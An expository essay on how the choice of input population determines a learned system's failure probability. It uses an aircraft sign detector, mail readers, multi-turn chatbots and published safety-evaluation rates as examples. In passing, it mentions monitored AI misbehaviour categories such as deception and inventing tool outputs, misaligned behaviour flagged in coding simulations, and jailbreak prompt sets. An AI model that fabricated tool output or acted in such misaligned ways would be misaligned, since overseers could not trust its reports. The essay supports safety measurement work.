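# The reference class problem for failure probabilities of learned systems

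## What a failure probability is and why it needs a reference class

The failure probability of a learned system is the chance that the system fails on an input. A learned system here means one fixed version of a system whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it as rules, such as an image classifier or a language model. The chance of failure depends on which inputs the system receives and how often it receives each one, so nobody can state it without first choosing a population of inputs. Philosophers have discussed the general form of this difficulty since the nineteenth century and call it the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of cases in which someone counts how often an event occurs to assign it a probability. Any single case belongs to many such classes, the frequency differs between them, and nothing about the case determines which class to use.

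In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) works through the design of an aircraft emergency braking system. A neural network detects the No Entry signs that mark restricted parts of an airport, using video from a forward-facing camera. One of the requirements he derives is that the network miss the sign in at most 10% of the test images that contain one. Suppose, in an invented extension of this example, that two teams measure the miss rate of such a detector in service. At a desert airport, 95% of the images are clear and 5% are poor because of rain, fog or low sun. At a coastal airport, half are clear and half are poor. At both airports, the detector misses the sign in 2% of the clear images and 20% of the poor ones. The desert team reports a miss rate of 2.9%, which meets the requirement, while the coastal team reports 11%, which does not. Both teams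 measured correctly, with identical software and the same definition of a miss.

More testing would not bring the two figures together. Pai calculates that about 26,400 independent images are enough to keep the chance that a measured error rate is more than 1.2 percentage points from the true one to at most one in a thousand. If each team collected that many, each would know its own figure to within about a point, but the eight-point gap between them would remain. A larger sample gives each team a more precise estimate of the rate for its own population, but it doesn't help determine which population is the right one.

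### Inputs, judges and weights

Defining a failure probability requires specifying what an input is, what a failure is and how often each input occurs. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) defines inputs and outputs broadly enough to cover both chatbots and agents that act over many steps. An input is whatever specifies the context of a session, such as a task, the opening of a prompt or the state of a software environment. The output can be one reply or an agent's entire run, including the log of every tool it used.

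A judging procedure then takes the output and returns 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. In Pai's detector, a correct response must include both the right label and the right box around the sign, so a team that ignored the boxes would report fewer misses from the same images. For open-ended outputs, developers often use a second language model as the judge because it is cheap. Li and colleagues treat such a judge's verdict as an imperfect stand-in for the true label, and their method corrects for this. Disagreements about judges are about what counts as a failure, but the two teams in the airport case use the same judge and still disagree.

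That leaves the weights. A test distribution, written D, is a reference class of inputs together with the weight that each input carries in the measurement, the weights adding up to one. Let f stand for the system and r(x) for its per-input failure rate, which is how often it fails when someone runs the same input x again and again. Then

p(f, D) = Σₓ D(x) · r(x)

The failure probability is the sum, over all inputs, of how often each input occurs times how often the system fails on it. With the images grouped by weather, this is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.029 for the desert airport and 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.11 for the coastal airport. If inputs vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum. The failure rate, by contrast, is the share of failures measured in an actual sample.

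Pai gives the formula for the special case of a trained network that no longer learns. Such a network is deterministic, so it always gives the same response to the same image, and that response is either right or wrong. This makes r(x) either 0 or 1 for every image, and the 2% and 20% above are averages over images the detector always gets right and images it always gets wrong. All of the chance in its failure probability comes from D, that is, from the uncertainty about which image will come next. With a language model that samples its replies at random, r(x) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and some of the chance comes from the system, but D still enters the sum in the same way.

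### John Smith and the next input

Venn's *The Logic of Chance* (1866, largely rewritten for the third edition of 1888) uses life insurance to illustrate the problem. Venn asks the reader to start with one man, John Smith, before choosing a mortality table. Smith is fifty. Suppose eight in ten men of that age live another eleven years. Smith is also an Englishman and has tuberculosis, and each of these attributes puts him in a different class with a different death rate. Venn finds "no logical grounds of decision" for choosing among these classes.

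When one class lies within another, as consumptive men do within men, Venn prefers the narrower class as long as it still has enough cases. Hans Reichenbach later turned this advice into a rule about the narrowest class. The problem is harder when the classes only partly overlap. Venn imagines that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen and benefits nine in ten consumptives. Both statistics apply to a consumptive Englishman deciding whether to go, and both may be true. Yet they are compatible with almost every consumptive Englishman dying there, and also with almost every one recovering. Venn agrees that in practice most people would go by the disease and disregard the birthplace, but he points out that this preference rests on medical knowledge that the two statistics do not contain.

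Reichenbach wrote in 1949 that to find the probability of an individual future event, "we must first incorporate the case in a suitable reference class". The same case fits several classes, and these yield different probabilities, so the question has no single answer until a class is chosen. Not everyone considers this a defect. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) opens its discussion with Reichenbach's passage but ends by denying that there is a real problem, and the philosopher Alan Hájek holds that probabilities were always relative to a condition. Either way, someone who wants a probability for John Smith has to specify the reference class.

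For a learned system, the next input or the coming year of use takes the place of John Smith, and failure takes the place of his death. The class is the population of inputs over which somebody counts failures. Suppose that tomorrow the braking system will receive an image, recorded at dusk, of a newly installed type of illuminated sign. If the detector has a low miss rate on illuminated signs and a high one at dusk, the image presents the same problem as the consumptive Englishman, because neither class contains the other and the two rates don't determine how likely the detector is to miss this sign. An engineer may well have views about how dusk affects a camera, but those views draw on knowledge of optics that the rates don't include, just as the doctor's views about lungs came from outside the statistics.

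Machine learning researchers already know the reference class problem from predictions about individuals. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) gives the example of Alice, whose risk of dying within twelve months depends on which of her many reference classes a forecaster uses. There, the model estimates a probability about a person, whereas a failure probability is about the model itself, and the reference classes consist of the inputs that people and circumstances produce.

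### Why a list of inputs is not enough

Venn and Reichenbach speak of classes, but a failure probability depends on how much each input counts as well as on which inputs are included. The two airport teams could hold copies of the same archive of clear and poor images and still report 2.9% and 11%, because they give the images different weights.

A test set has weights even when nobody chose them. The usual error rate is a plain average over the test samples. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) explains that this amounts to drawing from the data set with every sample equally likely. If a camera crew filmed ten times as much on one foggy morning as on any other day, that morning counts as much as ten other days. Weighting samples equally is therefore a decision about how often things happen, usually made for convenience by the person collecting the data. Li and colleagues draw a related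 contrast with ordinary software testing, which typically aims to cover the possible inputs and outputs evenly. Developers testing AI systems before release typically want the tests to match the distribution of actual use, in which some requests are frequent and others rare.

A list of cases fails more thoroughly when the class is infinite, because frequencies then also depend on the order of the cases, as Hájek has remarked. Suppose there are endless supplies of clear and poor images. If the detector sees them alternately, its running miss rate settles at 11%. If it sees the same images in a repeating pattern of nineteen clear to one poor, the rate settles at 2.9%, although the collection is unchanged. Reichenbach devoted a chapter of his calculus to the order of probability sequences. He described an order by selecting subsequences and comparing their frequencies with that of the whole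 sequence. He took this method from Richard von Mises but loosened it by not always requiring the frequencies to match. A test distribution avoids the problem by specifying the proportions of clear and poor images, such as 95 to 5 or 50 to 50, so the order no longer affects p(f, D).

The order of inputs can also matter in practice, when a system combines several of them before it acts. Pai's braking system gathers twelve responses from the detector as the aircraft approaches a sign, and it confirms the sign if at least six are hits. The whole component therefore fails if there are seven or more misses, which he allows in 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. He assumes, with reasons, that the twelve responses are independent. On that assumption, a detector with the coastal airport's 11% miss rate per image would fail to confirm a sign about 0.9 times in 10,000, which is within the limit. But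 fog does not come and go between one frame and the next. Suppose half of all approaches take place entirely in clear conditions, at 2% misses per image, and half entirely in poor ones, at 20%, with the misses independent once the weather is given. The component then fails about 20 times in 10,000, ten times the limit, even though the overall mix of images and the 11% miss rate are unchanged.

The sensible fix is to count each approach of twelve images as one input and assign weights to whole approaches. Choosing a reference class therefore includes deciding what counts as one input, and deriving a failure rate per approach from a rate per image requires an assumption about how the images in an approach are related. The same decision arises for an agent that takes hundreds of steps in a session.

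### One input or a whole deployment

Someone who asks for a system's failure rate may want to know how often it fails over many cases or how likely it is to fail in one particular case. Venn illustrates the difference with an insurance office and John Smith, a consumptive Englishman. He argues that the office could insure Smith at either the English rate or the consumptive rate without inconsistency. It need not know how many of its English clients are consumptive, because the English table already includes their deaths, so the premiums will be right over the whole of its business. Venn still thinks the only rational plan is to work out a separate rate for consumptive Englishmen. The office can stay solvent without that rate, but its solvency doesn't help Smith decide whether to sail.

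An airline's safety office is in the insurer's position. If its aircraft will record 100,000 images of signs at the coastal airport next year and the mix of weather stays the same, the office can plan for about 11,000 misses, a rate of 11%. But that rate is a poor guide for a pilot taxiing in fog, who wants to know how likely the detector is to miss a sign on this approach. The 11% is correct for the deployment as a whole, but it is not the rate in any kind of weather at the airport, where the detector misses either 2% of the images or 20%.

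The deployment question is easier, but it also requires choosing a class. The coming year is a single case too, and it can be classed as a year at this airport, a year at airports of this size, or perhaps the first year after a new terminal has changed the taxi routes. The safety office needs the operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs and conditions that a stated group of users produces in actual use, but it can only estimate the profile for a year that hasn't happened. Many safety figures implicitly depend on such estimates. Pai's limit of 2 in 10,000 was originally 4 in 10,000 per flight, and he halved it to allow for an average of two signs per flight and an average flight of four hours. An airport with six signs on its usual route would need a different limit.

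Developers of chatbots and agents must make the same guess with less information. They can test on past users' requests or recruit beta testers, the two sources that Li and colleagues mention, but there is no reason to expect beta testers to ask for the same things in the same proportions as later users. The paper's formal results assume a fixed target distribution of deployment inputs. They also extend to tests that draw tasks from another distribution, provided that the developer knows how the two differ.

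Venn also saw that people's responses to an estimate can make it wrong. His office can rely on the English table only while consumptives make up a steady share of its English clients. Once the consumptives learn that they would pay less by presenting themselves as consumptives, they do so, and the table for Englishmen becomes inaccurate although nobody's health has changed. Engineers now use the term distribution shift when the inputs a system receives differ from those on which they tested it. Suppose that the coastal airport publishes its finding that the detector does badly in fog, and controllers respond by holding aircraft at the gate until the fog lifts. The camera then receives fewer poor images, and the miss rate falls below 11% although the detector has not changed.

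## How the mix of inputs sets the failure rate

The mix of inputs can change which of two systems fails less often, as well as how often each one fails. Suppose that two software products read incoming mail. Reader A fails on 0.1% of printed letters and 8% of handwritten forms, while Reader B fails on 0.5% and 3%. At a bank where 99% of the documents are printed letters and the rest are handwritten forms, A is the better choice because it fails on 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 8% = 0.18% of documents, compared with 0.53% for B. At a clinic that receives as many forms as letters, B is better because it fails on 1.75% of documents, compared with 4.05% for A.

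If h is the handwritten share of the mail, A's failure rate in percent is 0.1 + 7.9h and B's is 0.5 + 2.5h. The order flips where the two rates are equal, which is when 5.4h = 0.4, or h is about 7.4%.

| Handwritten share | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.18% | 0.53% |
| 7.4% | 0.69% | 0.69% |
| 50% | 4.05% | 1.75% |

The order can flip only because each reader is better at one kind of document. A Reader C that failed on 0.05% of letters and 4% of forms would fail less often than A at every mix. But if C's developer tested it on the clinic's mail and A's developer tested A on the bank's, C's measured failure rate would be 2.03%, about eleven times A's 0.18%. This is Simpson's paradox, and it can mislead anyone who compares failure rates from different test sets.

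### How far the mix can move the rate

Changing the shares of letters and forms can't push A's rate below 0.1% or above 8%. The proof is short and works for any number of groups. Let the groups have failure rates r₁, r₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, …, with no weight negative and all of them adding up to one. The overall rate is

p = Σᵢ wᵢ · rᵢ

If we replace every rᵢ with the lowest group rate, m, no term in the sum gets larger, and the new sum is m because the weights add up to one. So p is at least m. In the same way, replacing every rᵢ with the highest group rate, M, shows that p is at most M.

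Some mix also produces any overall failure rate v between m and M. The rate is v when the worst group has weight (v − m)/(M − m) and the best group has the rest. For example, A has a failure rate of exactly 1% when the handwritten share of the mail is (1 − 0.1)/(8 − 0.1), or 11.4%.

The range of possible failure rates depends on how finely the inputs are divided. If A fails on 40% of forms in faded pencil, a mix of only those forms has a failure rate of 40%, well above the 8% for handwriting in general. If each input is its own group, a deterministic system that gets at least one input right and at least one wrong can have any failure rate from 0 to 100%, depending on the mix. Coarser groups give a narrower range, but it holds only while the failure rate within each group stays the same.

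Which repairs are worth making also depends on the mix. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), Zhao describes a study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Similarly, halving A's failures on handwriting would reduce the clinic's rate from 4.05% to 2.05%, but the bank's only from 0.18% to 0.14%.

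### Correcting a test for the wrong mix

Developers often test on a mix that they know differs from actual use, sometimes for good reason. Zhao distinguishes debug testing, which favours difficult or suspicious cases in order to find failures to repair, from acceptance testing, which gathers evidence about how the system will perform in use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction for classifiers in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They aim to estimate the probability of misclassification per random input, weighted by the operational profile. A test set that is half handwriting suits a developer who is debugging A, but the 4.05% failure rate measured on it would badly mislead the bank.

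Importance weighting can correct the figure without a new test. Suppose the developer ran A on 5,000 letters and 5,000 forms and counted 5 failures on the letters and 400 on the forms. Each document's weight is the share of its type in the bank's mail divided by the share of that type in the test. A letter gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 and a form gets 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. Each failure adds its document's weight to the total, and each success adds 0. The 5 failed letters contribute 9.9 and the 400 failed forms contribute 8. Dividing the total by all 10,000 documents gives 17.9/10,000 = 0.179%, the bank's rate.

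The method works because the test weights cancel. If T is the distribution used in the test and D is the one of interest, then

Σₓ T(x) · [D(x)/T(x)] · r(x) = Σₓ D(x) · r(x)

The right-hand side is the failure probability under D. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) gives the general form for continuous inputs and a version that divides by the average weight when the target distribution is known only up to a constant factor. Zhao points out that the method also lets testers oversample cases where they expect failures and correct for the oversampling afterwards.

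The correction needs test examples of every kind of input that will occur in use. Suppose the developer had tested A only on printed letters. The weight for forms would be 0.01 divided by zero, and there would be no test results for forms to apply it to. Even if the bank knew that 1% of its mail was handwritten, it could conclude only that A's failure rate was between 0.099%, if A read every form correctly, and 1.099%, if A misread them all. For the clinic, the same test results would give a range of 0.05% to 50.05%.

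Having a few examples of a type of input is better than having none, but each one then gets a large weight. Suppose the developer tests A on 10,000 documents from the bank's mail, 100 of them handwritten forms, and reweights the results for the clinic. Each letter now gets a weight of about 0.51 and each form gets 50, so one extra failure on a form raises the estimate by half a percentage point. The effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, measures how much precision is lost. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains that it equals the actual number of samples when all weights are equal and shrinks when a few dominate. Here it is about 396. This still overstates the precision, because the formula ignores where the failures occur, and nearly all of the clinic's failures occur on forms. Testing A on about 200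 documents from the clinic's own mail would give an equally precise estimate, because about 100 of them would be forms.

The loss grows quickly when inputs differ in many respects. Suppose documents have independent yes-or-no features, such as whether they are stamped or folded, each dividing the test documents 50/50 but the documents in use 90/10. Each feature multiplies the ratio of actual to effective sample size by 1.64 on average. With ten features, 10,000 test documents have an effective sample size of about 71. With twenty, a dozen or so documents would typically have most of the weight. *Importance Sampling* (2015) describes the extreme case in high dimensions, where a single sample has nearly all the weight and the effective sample size falls to one.

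Reweighting by group also assumes that the inputs within each group are alike in the test and in use. Suppose A fails on 2% of forms in block capitals and 14% of forms in joined-up writing, and the test contained equal numbers of each, which gives the 8% failure rate for handwriting. If nine in ten of the clinic's handwritten forms are in joined-up writing, A's failure rate there is 12.8% for handwriting and 6.45% for all mail. The reweighted estimate would still be 4.05%, and the effective sample size would not reveal the error. Splitting handwriting into two groups would solve this but leave fewer test documents in each. Venn's advice to prefer the narrower class only while it has enough cases involves the same trade-off.

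### Documents, pages and conversations

The bank and the clinic counted documents, but they could have counted pages. Suppose that the bank's printed letters are one page long and its handwritten forms are ten, and that staff must retype every page of a document that the software fails to read. Every 100 documents then contain 99 printed pages and 10 handwritten ones, so the handwritten share is 1% by document but 9.2% by page, which is past the crossing point. If length makes no difference to whether a reader fails, staff retype 0.82% of pages with A and 0.73% with B. The same failures on the same mail therefore make A the better reader per document and B the better reader per page.

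Changing the unit can also change the failure rate. Suppose a chatbot fails on 0.1% of its replies, and a conversation of 50 replies counts as a failure if any reply fails. If failures are independent, the chance that all 50 succeed is 0.999⁵⁰, so 4.9% of conversations fail, and a developer could truthfully publish either 0.1% or 4.9%.

Failures in the same conversation are rarely independent, though, and dependence can greatly change the share of conversations that fail. With the average held at 0.1% per reply, that share could be as high as 5%, if no two failures fell in the same conversation, or as low as 0.1%, if a failed conversation always failed in all 50 replies. If all failures occur in one conversation in a hundred, where a tenth of the replies fail, the average is still 0.1% per reply, but only 1.0% of conversations fail. Clustering lowers the failure rate here because a single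 bad reply is enough to fail a conversation. It raised the failure rate in Pai's braking system because that system fails only after several misses.

How the developer obtained the 0.1% also matters. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that language models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes. When the experimenters inserted more errors into the conversation history, accuracy at the hundredth turn fell further. Using larger models didn't remove the effect. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traces 70% to 90% or more of the errors it studied in multi-turn conversations to earlier wrong or misleading replies.

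Suppose the chatbot fails on 0.1% of replies until its first failure and on 10% after that. The share of failed conversations is still 4.9%, because all the additional failures occur in conversations that have already failed, but the average failure rate over all replies rises to 0.34%. A tester who measured this average and assumed that replies fail independently would predict that 15.6% of conversations fail, over three times too many. A tester could also predict too few failures if the 0.1% came from single questions in fresh sessions. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* also attributes part of the decline in accuracy to the length of the conversation. If the rate rose to 0.3% in the second half of each conversation, 9.5% of conversations would fail instead of 4.9%.

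Reliability engineers have started to model this dependence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, define reliability as the probability of completing a stated number of future tasks without a failure, but they assume that every task starts in a fresh session. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026), by Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, drops that assumption. In its model, a conversation is in one of several hidden states, each with its own success rates, and may move to another state after every task. The chance of n successes in a row is the success rate in the current state times the chance of n − 1 further successes, averaged over the possible next states.

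In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did long runs of benchmark tasks without the conversation being cleared. A statistical model with several hidden states improved predictions of later outcomes for Claude on reasoning tasks and for GPT-5.2 on coding tasks. This is some evidence of dependence between outcomes, but the experimenters constructed the order of the tasks, so it doesn't establish how strong the dependence is in ordinary conversations.

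Dependence also makes a test less informative than its size suggests. Suppose a test has 2,000 replies from 40 conversations, 50 from each, and any two replies in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.1. The standard formula for clustered samples divides the sample size by 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the test is about as informative as 340 independent replies. A tester who ignored this would get an error bar less than half as wide as it should be.

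### Wording and random sampling

People ask for the same thing in different words, and a language model may succeed with one version and fail with another. The wordings therefore need weights of their own. Zhao describes these weights separately from those of the tasks. With P(d) for how often task d occurs and K(x | d) for how often users express it as the input x, the failure probability becomes

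p = Σ_d P(d) · Σₓ K(x | d) · r(x)

A benchmark that uses one fixed wording per question gives that wording all of the weight in K.

Early measurements suggested that prompt format could greatly affect accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the content of each prompt but varied its separators, spacing, capitalisation and numbering, using only formats that a user might plausibly choose. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points of accuracy, and for one model, LLaMA-2-13B, the gap reached 76 points on some tasks. Changing the format sometimes also changed which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in another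 format 14% of the time.

Part of this sensitivity may come from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with twelve prompt templates. Under a rigid scoring rule that compared the probabilities of the answer options, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when a second language model judged the answers instead. Much of the variation under the rigid rule therefore came from how it defined failure. Some variation was real, however, since a human check across six benchmarks found that 27% of the questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others.

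In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) later altered multiple-choice questions without changing the correct answer, and found that the effect on accuracy depended on the kind of change. For seven of their eight models, the worst type of paraphrase lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points, which fits the finding of Hua and colleagues that modern models cope well with rephrasing. Typing errors and misplaced spaces had larger effects. The worst change of this kind lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. A single alteration changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

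These are differences between a clean prompt and the worst variant, so they don't give the failure probability for any group of users. Estimating that would require knowing how often those users make such errors. If one prompt in twenty contained the most harmful kind of error and the rest were clean, Claude's overall failure rate would rise by about 0.3 points, compared with 6.5 points if every prompt contained it.

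Random sampling adds variation even when the task and the wording stay the same. Suppose a chatbot receives two equally common requests. It always succeeds at the first. It fails at the second 20% of the time with the wording half the users choose, and 60% of the time with the wording the other half choose. The overall failure probability is 20%, and the variance of a single outcome, scored 0 or 1, is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Which request arrives contributes 0.04 of this variance, the user's wording contributes 0.02, and the chatbot's random sampling contributes 0.10.

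A tester who ran each wording once couldn't separate the last two and might attribute all 0.12 to wording, six times the correct amount. Romanou and colleagues find that changes to the prompt account for about half of the variance in correctness for most open-weight models and over a quarter for the commercial ones, but they ran each prompt once and so present these estimates as upper bounds. The overestimate may be small for Claude, which they ran at a setting that removes most of the randomness. Random sampling can account for a good deal of variation elsewhere. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) puts its share of the variance in creative output at 10% to 34%.

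Asking a model each question several times and averaging the results reduces the uncertainty from randomness in its answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) finds that when two models answer the same questions, this uncertainty usually exceeds the uncertainty from the choice of questions, so averaging makes the comparison much more precise. But the questions are still a sample, and Wang's estimate of how much the results might vary with another sample assumes that sample comes from the same population.

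## Published failure rates of one system on different populations

Published failure rates for a single model can differ by a factor of several hundred between populations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports two tests for content that OpenAI's policies forbid. The first used challenging examples from OpenAI's own traffic, built around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. GPT-5.5 gave a disallowed reply to 17.8% of the harassment prompts. For the second, OpenAI took conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and labelled these replies automatically. It estimates that about 0.056% of conversation turns would count as potential harassment. The rate on the challenging prompts is about 320 times as high, and OpenAI warns that such error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

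OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published seven weeks earlier, has figures from both kinds of test for nine categories. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured the same categories in GPT-5.4's traffic after its release. The table converts all three sets of results into disallowed replies per 100,000.

| Category | Challenging prompts | Representative prompts, before release | Actual traffic, after release |
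|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21,000 | 46.6 | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16,900 | 13.3 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6,700 | 47.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5,700 | 20.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3,400 | 5.0 | 12.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2,900 | 22.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 1,300 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0 | 0.9 | 4.6 |

The representative prompts gave failure rates within a factor of 2.5 of those in actual traffic in every category except extremism, where both rates are tiny. The challenging prompts gave rates about 60 to 1,230 times too high, except in two categories where the rates were zero.

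Much of the gap probably comes from the different denominators. A representative rate is a share of all the model's replies, and most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with harassment. If one turn in 200 involved harassment, GPT-5.4's 46.6 failures per 100,000 turns would all fall within 500 relevant turns, a failure rate of 9.3%. The 21% failure rate on the challenging prompts would then be only a little over twice the rate on ordinary prompts about the same subject. Without the real share of relevant turns, a reader can't tell how much of the gap comes from the rarity of the subject and how much from the difficulty of OpenAI's test.

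The order of the categories changes too. On the challenging prompts, GPT-5.4 fails two and a half times as often on violence as on sexual content, but in actual traffic, disallowed sexual content was eight times as common as disallowed violence. A safety team trying to prevent as many bad replies as possible would wrongly put violence ahead of sexual content if it relied on the challenging prompts.

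Some published scores differ for reasons other than the population. GPT-5.5 failed on 13.2% of the challenging prompts about hate, but OpenAI traced this score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies permit but the judge counted as failures. Scores for older models also change from card to card. GPT-5.1's failure rate on challenging prompts about non-violent wrongdoing is 16.3% in the March card and 1.0% in the April card. OpenAI explains that it uses the latest version of each older model and that results vary somewhat. But GPT-5.4's nine scores are identical in both cards, so these changes do not explain the gaps in the table.

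The representative estimates are hard to compare between models because each comes from traffic in a different period. The harassment estimate is 0.0466% for GPT-5.4 and 0.056% for GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 did better on the challenging prompts. OpenAI based the GPT-5.4 estimate on users' conversations with GPT-5.2, and the GPT-5.5 estimate on users' conversations with GPT-5.4. The increase could come from the model, the conversations or changes in the measurement.

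To test whether answers differ with the user's name, OpenAI chose over 600 prompts that it considers an order of magnitude more difficult than standard traffic. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, it divides the result by ten before publishing it. No single divisor would work for disallowed content, because the rate on challenging prompts is about 127 times the rate on representative prompts for violent wrongdoing and about 1,270 times for violence.

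OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) repeats the test with challenging prompts and the warning about average traffic. Its section on safe completions gives no rates on representative prompts to compare with the scores. The card also describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

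### Why developers collect hard cases

A set of challenging prompts is a fault-finding test, which Zhao calls debug testing. Zhao compares it to driving practice, where the instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres the learner finds difficult. A driving examination follows a fixed protocol meant to resemble ordinary roads. Counting mistakes during practice would help the instructor decide what to teach next, but would give a poor estimate of how often the learner will make them in everyday driving.

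Engineers can find failures to study with far fewer prompts if they use hard cases. At GPT-5.4's rates, 500 challenging prompts about harassment would produce about 105 disallowed replies, while collecting as many from representative traffic would take about 225,000 replies. Hard cases also make small improvements easier to measure. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it explained that recent models did almost perfectly on its standard set of disallowed requests, so the set was no longer useful for detecting such improvements. OpenAI built a more challenging set and planned to stop publishing results on the old one. Someone who compared failure rates from before and after the switch could easily conclude that the model had become less safe, when the questions had become harder.

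Collecting test cases from the failures of existing models also biases comparisons between models. Suppose that chatbots A and B each fail on 1% of requests, that their failures are unrelated, and that each always gives the same reply to the same request. A's developer collects 1,000 requests on which A failed and runs both chatbots on them. A fails on all 1,000 and B on about ten, although users of both see failures equally often. OpenAI expects a similar effect in one of its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. It says that lower refusal rates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are unsurprising on this set because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models.

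The same effect may explain GPT-5.4's zero failure rate for non-violent wrongdoing. If OpenAI built that part of the test around requests that earlier models handled badly, and GPT-5.4 handles those requests well, its remaining failures must be on other requests. The representative conversations were not selected for difficulty, so they included some of those other requests.

Representative testing seldom turns up rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that if a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including one. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and reweighting the results, but that would still miss failures that arise only when a new model has tools or abilities that the old conversations never used.

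### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether representative conversations from before a release can predict failure rates after it. They sampled recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used an automated audit to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and set a grading procedure for every category. After the release, they applied the same procedure to actual traffic and compared the failure rates from before and after.

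The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, requests from other companies' software and people who do not let OpenAI use their data. Its rates therefore describe the remaining ChatGPT conversations. The model's failure rates could be quite different at, for example, a bank that has built it into its own products.

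The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as harassment or the encouragement of delusions, and nine concern deception and related behaviour, such as inventing the output of a tool. They predicted rates for three releases, which makes 60 pairs of a category and a deployment. On a logarithmic scale, which compares rates by their ratio, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91.

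That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-5.4's actual rates ranged from about 2 per 100,000 for one category to about 320 for another, and kinds of misbehaviour that are common in one model tend to be common in the next. On the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

The comparisons with baselines are more informative. One baseline is this assumption that nothing changes. The other converts scores on challenging prompts into predicted rates for actual traffic. For each category, the researchers fitted a line relating the logarithm of the score to the logarithm of the actual rate for three earlier models, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate. This conversion did poorly for non-violent wrongdoing, where GPT-5.4's perfect score led to a prediction of 0.7 disallowed replies per 100,000.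 The simulation predicted 12.0, and the rate in actual traffic was 11.4.

The simulation was better than the challenging prompts at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. It got the direction right in 12 of the 13 cases where the actual rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, while the challenging prompts got 7 right. Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16. The simulation also estimated the size of GPT-5.4's rates more accurately in six of nine categories. The statistical test gave p = 0.047, but the researchers corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes, and they say the result should not count as confirmatory.

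The simulation scored no better on average than the assumption of no change, although it scored better in 11 of 20 categories. The researchers had chosen the scoring rule in advance and registered it. The rule penalises a forecast according to how improbable it makes the observed number of failures. The simulation did best where failure rates had changed most, with smaller errors in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the other 9. A developer can't fully exploit this because nobody knows before the release which rates will change.

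The researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat to see how much the source of the conversations matters. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, when volunteers got free access to the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing what they wrote. Each of three newer models answered 100,000 of these conversations. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent traffic to 2.44 with WildChat. If the true rate were 40 per 100,000, an estimate off by a factor of 1.75 would be 70 or about 23, and one off by a factor of 2.44 would be about 98 or 16. Estimates from WildChat still correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time.

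An outside auditor without access to OpenAI's records could therefore learn something from WildChat. But all the tests were of OpenAI's models, and WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT, so it may be less informative about the users of another company's chatbot.

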